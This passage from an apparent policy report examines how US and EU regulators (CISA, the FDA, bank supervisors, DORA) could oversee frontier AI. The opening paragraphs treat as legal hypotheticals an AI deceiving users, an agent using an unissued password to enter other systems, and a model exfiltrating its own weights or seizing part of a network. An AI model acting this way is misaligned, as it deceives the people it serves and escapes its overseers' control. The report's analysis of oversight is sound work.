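The remaining case is a model that misbehaves by itself. A model that lies to its users or quietly does bad work has not caused a cyber incident. If an agent with permission to manage a company's servers deletes the wrong database, it has disrupted the business, but the company had authorised it to work there. The proposal also excludes incidents that "an entity" causes in good faith while doing what the system's owner specifically requested. CISA's example is a contractor who misconfigures a device and causes an outage, and an agent's mistake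 looks similar. However, CISA interprets "entity" elsewhere in the proposal as a person or organisation, not software, so the exclusion would have to apply to the company that runs the agent.

An agent that finds a password nobody gave it and uses it to get into another system is much closer to an intruder. The definition of a cyber incident refers to an "occurrence" and doesn't require a human attacker, and the first three results count "regardless of cause". On this reading, a developer would have to report a model that copied its own weights to an outside server, or an agent that took over part of its network. But one could argue that everything the agent did on the developer's own machines was authorised, because the developer lawfully started it there. The wording proposed in 2024 doesn't settle this, though the final rule could do so with one sentence.

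Under the proposal, a company that suffers serious damage from an unknown cause would have to report it if it reasonably believes the cause may have been unauthorised. It could decline to report only if it were certain that the cause was lawful. A developer that noticed strange activity in its training cluster and couldn't tell whether a hacker or its own agent was responsible would therefore have to report it, provided the activity had done enough damage. But if an agent left the developer's systems intact and did its damage elsewhere, the developer would not have experienced an incident.

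### Voluntary sharing under the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, also called "CISA", protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators" with each other or with the government, but does not require them to share. These indicators include an attacker's internet addresses and descriptions of the malware used. A company that follows the Act's procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal information, is safe from lawsuits over the sharing and gets an antitrust exemption for it.

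AI developers can sometimes see a cyberattack being prepared in their customers' requests, and the Act lets them pass the technical details to the likely targets with less legal risk. The Act probably would not protect a general warning about how good a new model is at hacking, because an indicator describes a threat or a vulnerability, not a product's abilities. The Act does not cover evidence that users are seeking help with biological weapons.

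The Act lapsed for six weeks after its expiry date of 30 September 2025. Congress has since extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). In November, three dozen business groups asked for a ten-year renewal and cited AI threats as a reason for urgency (Geller, *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, 2026). They want Congress to include the renewal in the annual defence bill, but a standoff over it had already lasted more than a year (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). Congress had not passed a long-term renewal by early December.

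If the Act lapses again, companies can still share information, and what they shared earlier stays protected. Information shared after the lapse would not have the Act's protection, so cautious lawyers would probably advise companies to share less.

### Grid, pipeline and water rules

Other bodies have the powers over private infrastructure that CISA lacks. Large electricity companies, for example, must follow the Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, an industry body, writes these standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves them under a 2005 amendment to the Federal Power Act. Fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day. The standards cover the high-voltage network and the larger power stations but not most local distribution lines.

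The standards are much more specific than NIS2. An operator must sort its control systems by the damage their failure could do, restrict access to them, train staff and assess its suppliers. It must check for new security patches on its more important systems at least every 35 days, and then has another 35 days to install each one or write a plan for managing the risk without it. An operator can therefore comply while leaving a serious flaw open for about two months. These deadlines are easy to audit, but two months looks long now that models can break into networks without human help. In June 2025 the Commission also approved a standard that will require operators to watch for intruders moving around inside their most important networks, with the first deadlines in 2028.

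Pipelines had no binding cyber rules until May 2021, when ransomware led Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel line to the US East Coast for several days. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) then used its emergency powers to issue directives to about 100 operators of critical pipelines. The operators must report incidents to CISA within 24 hours and separate their control systems from their office networks, so that fuel can keep flowing if the office network fails. They must also control access, monitor for intruders, patch according to risk, and get TSA's approval of their plan for doing all this. TSA has issued the directives for about a year at a time, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule to replace them.

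Cybersecurity at water systems is much less regulated. A 2018 law requires systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and write emergency plans. In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency told states to add cybersecurity to their routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the instruction that October after several states sued.

Under CISA's own powers, only federal civilian agencies now have to report incidents to it. Mascellino mentions only these agencies, but the pipeline directives and the grid standards also require some reports to CISA. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* points out that a utility may have to report the same incident to several agencies, each with its own deadline and definition. These rules bind AI developers only through the questions that operators have to ask their suppliers.

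### CISA's capacity

CISA lost about a third of its staff in 2025, roughly 1,000 people. By September 2026, it was close to filling hundreds of critical vacancies (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). Once the CIRCIA rule takes effect, CISA will have to read reports from some 300,000 organisations and turn them into warnings quickly enough to be useful.

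CISA's strongest power is issuing cyber directives that federal agencies have a legal duty to follow. In September 2026, Federal News Network reported an inspector general's finding that the government's cyber directives "lack teeth". CISA can't fine an agency that misses a deadline, but it can report the failure to the White House budget office, which has some control over the agency's money.

More than 100,000 software vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026). The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the rise to AI. CISA has long funded the international list that gives each flaw a number, and the contract to run it nearly expired in April 2025.

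Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, and that share has hardly changed. This supports CISA's approach of making agencies fix the exploited flaws first. But the number of recorded flaws has more than doubled, so the number exploited has too, to roughly 1,400 so far this year. CISA sets deadlines for federal agencies to fix the exploited flaws in its catalogue, and the larger electricity companies have their 35-day cycles. Most other private networks in the United States have no federal deadline for fixing any exploited flaws.

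## FDA rules for medical software

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop a company from selling software that counts as a medical device, whereas CISA can warn a hospital that its software has a dangerous flaw but can't stop its sale. A company that sells a device without the required authorisation breaks federal law. Whether software is a device depends mostly on what its maker intends it for, so the FDA may review one product built on a frontier model but not another built on the same model.

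### How software becomes a device

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article that its maker intends to diagnose, cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or any function of the body. The FDA's guidance document *General Wellness* (2026) reproduces this definition. Software that meets this definition is a device unless Congress has excluded it.

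The FDA judges this intended use by the company's labels, advertising and other statements, and it can also consider how the company designed and sells the product. A disclaimer helps the company but isn't decisive. An app that promises to help people relax is not a device, but the same app becomes one if its maker says it treats an anxiety disorder.

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class I covers simple products such as tongue depressors, most of which need no review before sale. Class II covers moderate-risk products, including most software that reads scans. Class III covers products whose failure could kill, such as pacemakers.

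A Class II device usually reaches the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, known as the predicate, and often does so without a clinical trial. If a new device of low or moderate risk has no predicate, the maker can ask for a De Novo classification, which creates a category that later products can use for comparison. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, which requires scientific evidence, usually including clinical trials, that the device is safe and effective.

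After the sale, the maker must run a quality system and report deaths and serious injuries connected with the device. The FDA can order a recall if a device is likely to cause serious harm, and it can ask a court to seize products or stop their sale.

### The decision-support exclusion

Clinicians use a great deal of software that offers advice, such as warnings that two drugs interact badly. In the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, Congress took some of it out of the definition of a device. To qualify, software must meet all four of these criteria:

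1. It is not meant to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It is meant to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's record or clinical guidelines.
3. It is meant to support or give recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
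4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, and so not rely primarily on the software.

Small differences can decide whether software is a device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) treats one blood glucose result from a laboratory as medical information but a stream of readings from a glucose monitor as a pattern, so software that analyses the stream is a device. Software that advises patients instead of professionals fails the third criterion. A sepsis alarm fails the fourth, because a doctor in a hurry has no time to check its reasoning and is more prone to "automation bias", the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion.

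The fourth criterion is the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA recommends that the maker explain in plain language how it developed and validated the algorithm, what data it used, and how the logic applies to the patient. In one FDA example, a tool trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The tool meets the other criteria, but it is a device because its maker doesn't tell the clinician enough about the inputs, the data or the reasons for a recommendation. A company that builds on someone else's frontier model may not have this information. It could still try to comply by showing the passages from the patient's record and the guidelines that support each recommendation, since the FDA accepts other approaches if the clinician can check the advice.

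### The January 2026 guidance

On 6 January 2026 the FDA reissued its guidance on clinical decision support software and on general wellness products. It replaced the decision support document again on 29 January to make a minor correction. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). FDA guidance explains how the agency interprets the law but doesn't bind companies or courts.

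The main change concerns software that gives a clinician a single recommendation. Under the 2022 version, such software was generally a device, whereas software that offered a list of options might not be. This could encourage makers to add options that no sensible doctor would choose. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. This policy covers, for example, a tool that recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. It also covers a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but the FDA will still regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours.

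Software that gives a single recommendation is still legally a medical device. The FDA has only said that it won't enforce device requirements for such products, and a later commissioner could change that policy without an act of Congress.

Gonzalez and Newberger, lawyers who specialise in the FDA, write in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) that neither document specifically mentions artificial intelligence, though the decision-support guidance does list "AI/ML techniques" in passing. But some of the guidance's new examples describe work that language models do well. The FDA does not intend to regulate software that drafts the summary of a radiology report from the radiologist's written findings, even with a specific diagnostic recommendation, as long as a professional reviews and finalises it. It will regulate the software as a device if the software analyses the image itself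 or bases its recommendation on information that nobody can trace to well-understood and accepted sources. The second condition could be a problem for a model trained on a large part of the internet.

The FDA's new wellness policy now lets a watch or wristband estimate blood pressure, blood glucose or blood oxygen without being treated as a medical device, if it doesn't pierce the skin and its maker intends the numbers only for wellness. The product must not name diseases, guide treatment or claim medical accuracy. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) describes the change as a shift in what the FDA considers low risk. Only six months before the change, the agency had sent the wearable maker WHOOP a warning letter about a blood pressure feature.

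Lawyers disagree about how much these changes matter. Covington doesn't see a fundamental deregulatory shift, and Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the decision-support changes incremental. Gonzalez and Newberger consider them more than minor, and found it unusual that the FDA made them without asking for public comment. The FDA has changed nothing for software that reads scans, but it has removed a real obstacle for software that reads text and advises doctors, and text is the input frontier models handle most easily.

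### Updates after clearance

A significant change to a cleared device normally requires a new submission, which is impractical for software that its maker retrains every few months. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Act has let the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. It can then make those changes without a new submission, but a major change to the intended use still requires one.

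The FDA accepted the first predetermined change control plans in 2020, before Congress had authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). By 2025, 10.2% of newly cleared AI devices had one, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA Approved AI Medical Devices List*. UpDoc, a diabetes app that talks to patients through a language model, also has one, according to its FDA clearance letter.

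A change plan works when the device maker controls the changes. A company that builds a device on a frontier model usually doesn't, because the model's developer may alter or retire it for reasons unrelated to medicine. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. One of its questions is how device makers should detect and evaluate changes to another company's model, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, advises makers in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) to negotiate a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes. A hospital software company may not have the bargaining power to get either.

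### Cybersecurity of connected devices

Since March 2023, makers of new medical devices that contain software and can connect to the internet have had to show the FDA that the devices meet cybersecurity requirements before selling them. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires a plan for finding and fixing flaws after the sale, and processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and "related systems" are secure. The maker must supply patches on a regular cycle, or as soon as possible if a critical flaw could cause uncontrolled risks. It must also list the device's software components, including open-source ones.

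Section 524B is stronger than any rule CISA can impose on hospitals, and it binds the device maker, which is best placed to fix security flaws in the device. If software that reads scans sends images to a frontier model on another company's servers, those servers may count as a related system, and the device maker would then have to answer for security it doesn't control. But section 524B doesn't cover devices authorised before it took effect unless a change to the device requires a new submission. Hospitals often keep scanners for ten years or more, so many that it doesn't cover will stay in use for some time.

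### One model in three products

Suppose three companies sell products based on the same frontier model.

| Product | What its maker sells it for | FDA review before sale? |
|---|---|---|
| General chatbot | Answering questions on any subject | No |
| Summarising tool | Drafting discharge papers from a patient's record, for a clinician to check | Usually not, if it meets the four criteria |
| Scan reader | Finding signs of disease in medical images | Yes |

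The chatbot may give medical advice every day, but its maker doesn't sell it for that purpose. The FDA lists patient summaries such as discharge papers among its examples of decision support that can fall outside the device definition. The summarising tool would become a device if its maker added an alarm for sepsis. The scan reader analyses images, so it fails the first criterion even if a radiologist checks every result.

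According to IntuitionLabs, the FDA has cleared software from the company Aidoc that uses a broadly trained model to triage scans. The trade publication MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but, according to a spokesperson for its parent department, none that used generative AI.

This seems to conflict with the clearance UpDoc received on 23 December 2025 for what it describes as the first cleared software with patient-facing language models, as McGuireWoods reports. The department may not count UpDoc's app as a generative device because the language model doesn't make the medical decision. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the model only conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm adjusts the insulin dose under a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA put the app in the same category as drug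 dose calculators.

The base model and its developer stay outside the FDA's review in all three cases. In its August paper, the agency wrote that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices", as Innolitics quotes it. The company that sells the scan reader must show that the finished product works. The legal definition of a device includes components, but the FDA's registration and quality rules largely exempt companies that only make components for others. A developer that sells a general-purpose model also doesn't intend it for medical use. If the developer sold its own scan reader, it would be a device maker for that product only.

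The FDA is considering letting developers of base models submit a confidential "master file" on a model's design, training data and known medical failures, which device makers could refer to, with permission, in their own applications. Filing would be voluntary and would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). The FDA asks what would make such a file useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". The file could help device makers, but the FDA would gain no power over a developer that declined to submit one.

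### Chatbots and mental health

As of early December 2026, the FDA had not brought general chatbots under its review, although many people use them for medical purposes. Nearly a quarter of language-model users in a study published in *JMIR Mental Health* had used one for their mental health. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, cited the study at an FDA advisory committee meeting in 2025 and said that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists, according to MedTech Dive. It isn't clear that such a claim would make the chatbot a medical device. The FDA considers the company's intent, and a sentence that a model generates in conversation is weaker evidence of intent than an advertisement.

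The FDA has taken smaller steps on mental health. Its TEMPO pilot lets companies collect data on digital health products in real use without prior authorisation. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. In September 2026, the agency's device centre listed as "under construction" its guidance on what clinical evidence makers of digital mental-health devices should provide. Neither step covers a general chatbot that someone uses as a therapist.

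The August discussion paper could matter more in the long run. The FDA proposes to rate a generative AI function by how far it directs or takes action and by the consequences of a wrong answer. Advice on a cream for poison ivy would rate low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care would rate high. Adding "talk to your doctor" would not lower the rating. The agency also recognises that a chat can start with general information and drift into directing the user's care. But Covington points out that the paper doesn't settle which functions are devices, the most important question for chatbots.

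The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is not guidance. It states that it sets no expectations for applicants and takes no position on whether the FDA has the legal authority to implement its ideas. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the agency received hundreds of comments, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Formal policy could take months or years.

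### The FDA and catastrophic risks

The FDA does very well on two of the four tests because it acts before harm occurs and can keep a product off the market until the maker has shown that it is safe enough. NIS2 authorities can order a company to improve its security, and CISA can order federal agencies to stop using a product, but neither can require evidence of safety before a company sells a model.

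The FDA does badly on the other two tests because its powers apply only to products with a medical purpose and bind only the companies behind those products. A chatbot that helps a novice grow a dangerous pathogen has no medical purpose. A specialised biology model that researchers use to look for new drugs usually doesn't count as having one either, because the FDA reviews the drug and not the tools used to discover it.

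Even when the FDA reviews a device built on a frontier model, it focuses on the safety of the device's intended use. For a device that needs premarket approval, the Act requires the agency to weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury or illness from using the device as labelled. Getting the same model to plan a cyberattack would fall outside that use. In a 510(k) review, the FDA bases the intended use on the proposed labelling. If it expects people to use the device in another, harmful way, it can require a warning on the label, but this would not deter an attacker.

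Section 524B helps somewhat against cyberattacks by making new hospital equipment harder to break into. The FDA's ideas for AI agents are also relevant to loss of control. Under the August paper, a maker might have to show that its agent notices when a tool has failed and stops for human approval before doing anything irreversible. The proposed tests also include prompt injection and other attempts to push a device beyond its permitted role. These tests are sensible for any agent, but the FDA would apply them only to medical devices.

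### Approval as a model for frontier AI

Some people want an agency with similar powers over frontier models. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that AI systems should go through a safety review like the FDA's before wide deployment. The main argument is that an approval requirement makes the company produce evidence of safety before release. A developer that may release a model unless someone proves it dangerous has little reason to look hard for dangers.

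The thalidomide case supports this argument. In 1960 and 1961, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the drug because its maker's safety data were inadequate. Thalidomide was already on sale in Europe, where it caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first refused, but the United States avoided most of the harm because the company had to show that the drug was safe.

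Critics reply that a general-purpose model has no single intended use to test against. A drug trial can test whether a given dose helps patients with a given disease, but no trial can test whether a frontier model "works", because its customers use it to write software, draft contracts and plan holidays. The FDA has met a similar problem within medicine. MedTech Dive reports that the agency thinks generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs to test.

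The FDA tentatively proposes to evaluate a device as medical schools and licensing boards evaluate doctors, without testing it on every possible patient. RAPS's *FDA Seeks Feedback on Framework for Regulating GenAI Devices* quotes the agency as saying its approach is "inspired, at a high level," by how clinicians are evaluated. The device would first take standard tests of its knowledge, safety and reliability with different kinds of patients. Depending on the risk, the maker might then run it silently alongside ordinary care, try it on actors playing patients, or carry out a full clinical study. The device's intended use still determines which tests it must pass.

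For frontier models, a regulator could test for particular dangers instead. AISI tested whether GPT-6 Astra could break into a simulated network, and it didn't need to know what customers would use the model for. The objection about intended use is therefore strong against requiring proof that a model is effective, but weaker against requiring proof that it lacks, or safely guards, a few named abilities. However, these tests can miss abilities that nobody thought to look for. A regulator that found a danger would also have to decide how much of it to accept. A trial can measure both the benefits and the risks of a scan reader, which fall on the same patients. For a frontier model, the regulator would have to weigh its usefulness to hundreds of millions of people against a small chance of a mass-casualty attack, which no trial can measure.

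Some parts of the FDA's system would also be poor templates for regulating frontier AI. Most AI devices take the 510(k) route, where clearance depends on similarity to an earlier product. A regulator that cleared GPT-6 Astra because it resembled GPT-5.6 Sol would have missed the most important difference between them, the jump in hacking ability that AISI found.

The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before it goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has been reluctant to do this, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers. The approach suits a device that might misread one scan in a thousand, because monitoring can reveal the errors while they are still few. It is much less suitable when the first failure could be catastrophic, or when anyone can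 download a model's weights and nobody can recall them.

The models that attacked Hugging Face were not yet on sale, so an approval system for frontier models would need to apply before a model goes on sale. FDA rules offer a partial precedent, since a company generally needs the agency's permission to test a device on patients if the trial poses a significant risk to them. The equivalent for AI would be to require permission to run a highly capable model as an agent, even in a sandbox.

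## Model-risk guidance and cyber rules for banks

Bank supervisors oversee banks and don't normally approve the products banks use, whereas the FDA reviews a medical device before its maker can sell it. Supervisors expect a bank to control its software whether it wrote the software or bought it. In the United States, three federal agencies share this work: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Their examiners can ask for a bank's records, question its staff and make it change what it does.

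### SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance

Banks use quantitative models to estimate things they can't observe, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Model risk is the risk of loss from a wrong model or from a good model used for the wrong purpose. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, traces the rules on model risk to the 2008 financial crisis. Banks had relied on models that underestimated how far losses would move together under extreme stress, and had too little independent review to catch the mistake.

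The Federal Reserve and the OCC responded in April 2011 with a supervisory letter known as SR 11-7, which the FDIC adopted in 2017. Under SR 11-7, examiners expected a bank to keep an inventory of its models and have independent reviewers validate each one by checking its theory and data and comparing its predictions with what later happened. The bank then had to monitor the model in use, because a model fitted to a growing economy can fail in a recession. Every stage required "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts independent enough to be honest and influential enough to get the model changed.

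Effective challenge is hard to achieve, even in a bank with the right departments. In early 2012, JPMorgan's investment office adopted a new model of how much its credit trades could lose. The trades eventually lost more than $6 billion. According to the bank's own report a year later, staff copied figures by hand into the spreadsheets that ran the model, and one formula divided by a sum instead of an average, which made the trades look less risky. The investment office had pressed the bank's model reviewers to hurry, which may have led them to overlook flaws.

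People who design oversight for AI have often borrowed from SR 11-7, because frontier models also leave organisations relying on a tool that most of their managers can't check. Effective challenge transfers well. A developer that adopted it would give a team that didn't build the model the power to delay its release. Validation transfers less well, at least for the worst risks. A bank can compare years of predicted defaults with actual defaults, but a developer has no record of past AI catastrophes to check its forecasts against.

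### The April 2026 replacement

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7. Its replacement is the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, which the OCC issued on the same day as Bulletin 2026-13. Two law firms compared the old and new texts, in Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) and Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The main differences are these:

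| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | No size threshold, until the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets for its own banks | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| What counts as a model | Almost any quantitative method that produces estimates | Complex methods only, without generative or agentic AI |
| Validation | A review of each model at least once a year | No fixed schedule, but generally before first use |
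| Board of directors | Approves the policies and reviews them every year | No specific duties |
| Models bought from a supplier | Get evidence from the supplier, validate independently, and plan for losing the supplier | Understand the model and monitor its results |
| Effect of ignoring it | Unclear, since the text referred to "supervisory expectations" | No supervisory criticism for that alone |

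Fewer than 100 of the more than 4,000 banks in the United States have over $30 billion in assets, but together they hold most of the industry's assets. The model-risk guidance can also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies heavily on complex models.

SR 11-7 was never formally binding either, but banks treated it as if it were. Orrick describes substantial spending on validation cycles and documentation, and the American Banker article notes that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule. The new text says it sets no enforceable standards, but a footnote preserves the agencies' power to act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of model risk. Examiners can therefore no longer fault a bank just for skipping a validation, but they can still act if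 the omission endangers the bank.

Another footnote excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The agencies call both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers conventional statistical models and other kinds of AI. Frontier models are generative, so the main US guidance on bank models applies to a complex statistical model that predicts loan defaults but not to a frontier model used for the same job.

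### What still applies to generative AI

According to the same footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls on any tool the guidance leaves out. Sullivan & Cromwell concludes that generative and agentic AI remain subject to the supervisory expectations that apply to banks in general. A June 2026 opinion article in American Banker, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the agencies left these tools out because no fixed framework could keep up with them.

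This reading is legally sound. Congress long ago gave the agencies power to stop unsafe or unsound banking practices, fine those responsible and remove bank officers, whatever technology was involved. But the general duty gives banks little idea of how much testing is enough, and examiners no specific standard to cite. The agencies have also made it harder for examiners to criticise banks. In October 2026 the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat asked them to scrap these limits, warning that they could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

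When the agencies replaced SR 11-7, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said they planned to ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. The OCC repeated the plan in a May report, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*, but the agencies do not appear to have issued the request by early December. They had asked the industry similar questions in 2021, in the FDIC's *Request for Information and Comment on Financial Institutions' Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

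On 4 November 2026 the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners to assess banks' use of "Super Intelligence", which is now its name for AI, following an executive order. The framework is aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems and covers sixteen topics, from testing to suppliers. It ranks risk by what could go wrong rather than by how sophisticated the technology is, so a simple program that can start payments may deserve tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

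Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework creates no duties for banks and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves with it. The framework shows banks what examiners might ask, but not which answers would satisfy them.

The umbrella group for state regulators, who supervise about 79% of US banks, published a similar document in September. It contains questions, lists of documents and risk tiers that examiners may use for AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). State attorneys general want Congress to go further. Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026) contrasts their position with that of the federal agencies, which spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance. Harker, a former president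 of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, however, thinks examiners already have tools to make sure these systems operate safely (*Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, 2026).

### Example: a frontier model that decides on loans

Suppose a national bank with $200 billion in assets uses a frontier model to decide on personal loans. The model reads each application and the applicant's bank statements, recommends a decision and writes a reason for it. A loan officer clicks to confirm.

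The bank is large enough for SR 26-2, but the model is generative, so the guidance doesn't apply to it. If the frontier model only extracted the applicant's income and passed it to a complex statistical scoring model, the guidance would cover the scoring model but not the extraction step. The OCC withdrew its 1997 bulletin on credit scoring models in April, along with SR 11-7, so that bulletin doesn't apply either.

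OCC examiners can still ask who approved the system, how the bank tested it, which data it can see, and how often loan officers overrule it. If the officers confirm 99% of its recommendations within seconds, an examiner might doubt that they are reviewing them. The OCC and the Federal Reserve were already questioning banks about AI in lending by June, according to Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026).

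The most specific legal duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974. It forbids discrimination in lending on grounds such as race and sex, and entitles a rejected applicant to the specific reasons that actually led to the decision. A language model can generate a plausible explanation that had nothing to do with its recommendation, so the bank needs better evidence than that explanation. It could, for instance, rerun a rejected application with a higher income to see whether the recommendation changes. If the bank can't identify the real reasons, the supervisor can require it to stop using the model for loans.

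Much less of this applies to the developer. The bank can ask what data the developer used in training and how the model performs for different groups of applicants, but the developer can refuse to answer. Even for the models it covers, SR 26-2 accepts that a supplier may withhold code, data and methods. It advises banks to compare the model's results with real outcomes, but borrowers may not default for a year or two, and by then the developer may have replaced the model.

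The bank is also unlikely to recover much if the model causes a large loss. According to the first American Banker article, suppliers' contracts cap their liability at twelve months of fees. A supervisor unhappy with the developer's answers can put pressure on the bank, and the bank can threaten to leave. This may work well if dozens of large banks make the same demand, but one bank has little leverage over a developer with hundreds of millions of users.

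### US powers over suppliers

The Bank Service Company Act of 1962 lets US banking agencies directly examine and regulate certain services that an outside company performs for a bank, as if the bank performed them itself. These services include bookkeeping and statistical work, so the Act might well cover a developer that hosts a credit model. But the power extends only to work done for the bank. Examiners could check whether the developer protects applicants' data and keeps the service running, but they would have no reason under the Act to check whether the same model can help someone make a pathogen.

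Suppliers under that Act also have a reporting duty. A bank must tell its regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours, as Pape's *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (2026) notes. Under the same rule, a supplier must alert affected banks as soon as possible if an incident disrupts its services to them for four hours or more. The rule would therefore require a developer to warn its bank customers about an outage of that length, but not about a dangerous ability that it discovered in its model during testing.

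On 11 September 2026 the agencies proposed new guidance on suppliers to replace their 2023 version. Banks would remain liable for what suppliers do when performing regulated banking activities, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026). The guidance would not be binding even once final. The agencies have extended the comment deadline to 16 December, according to Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

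The agencies also want closer oversight of "core providers", the companies that run banks' main account systems. According to Campbell's *Regulators propose new guidance on core providers* (2026), the agencies said these companies sometimes give banks little transparency and can disrupt banks' checks on them. If banks struggle to get answers from companies whose main business is serving banks, they will probably do no better with frontier AI developers, for whom banks are one market among many.

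### DORA and critical suppliers in the EU

The EU has a stronger system for supervising suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a regulation that has applied since 17 January 2025, largely replaces NIS2 for banks, insurers and other financial firms. DORA has no exception for generative AI. It covers digital services that financial firms buy on a continuing basis, which almost certainly includes access to a frontier model over the internet.

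Under DORA, a bank must manage its technology risks, keep backups, and test its important systems every year. Authorities also select the most significant firms for a harder test, in which specialists attack live systems using the methods of real criminals. These firms must take the test at least every three years. A bank must send a first report of an incident within four hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it.

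A bank must also keep a register of its technology contracts and assess whether it depends too heavily on one supplier. If a supplier supports a critical or important function, the contract must let the bank and its supervisors inspect and audit the supplier, and the bank must have a plan for ending the arrangement. A European bank could therefore use a frontier model for lending only if the developer granted these rights, which an American bank might request without getting.

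DORA also lets the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets directly oversee suppliers they designate as "critical". They base the designation on how many financial firms depend on a supplier, for which functions, and how hard it would be to replace. One authority becomes the supplier's lead overseer and can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes. It can fine a supplier up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day the supplier refuses to cooperate with an investigation, for up to six months.

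A supplier has 60 days to accept a recommendation from the overseer or explain its refusal, which the authorities can make public. The overseer can't fine the supplier for refusing, but as a last resort national authorities can order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. The strongest sanction still works through the supplier's customers, but it applies to many of them at once.

The authorities published their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. The 19 companies included the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but no company that mainly develops AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The cloud companies also sell access to frontier models, so overseers can examine part of how those models reach banks. The authorities update the list every year and could add a developer if enough banks came to depend on its models.

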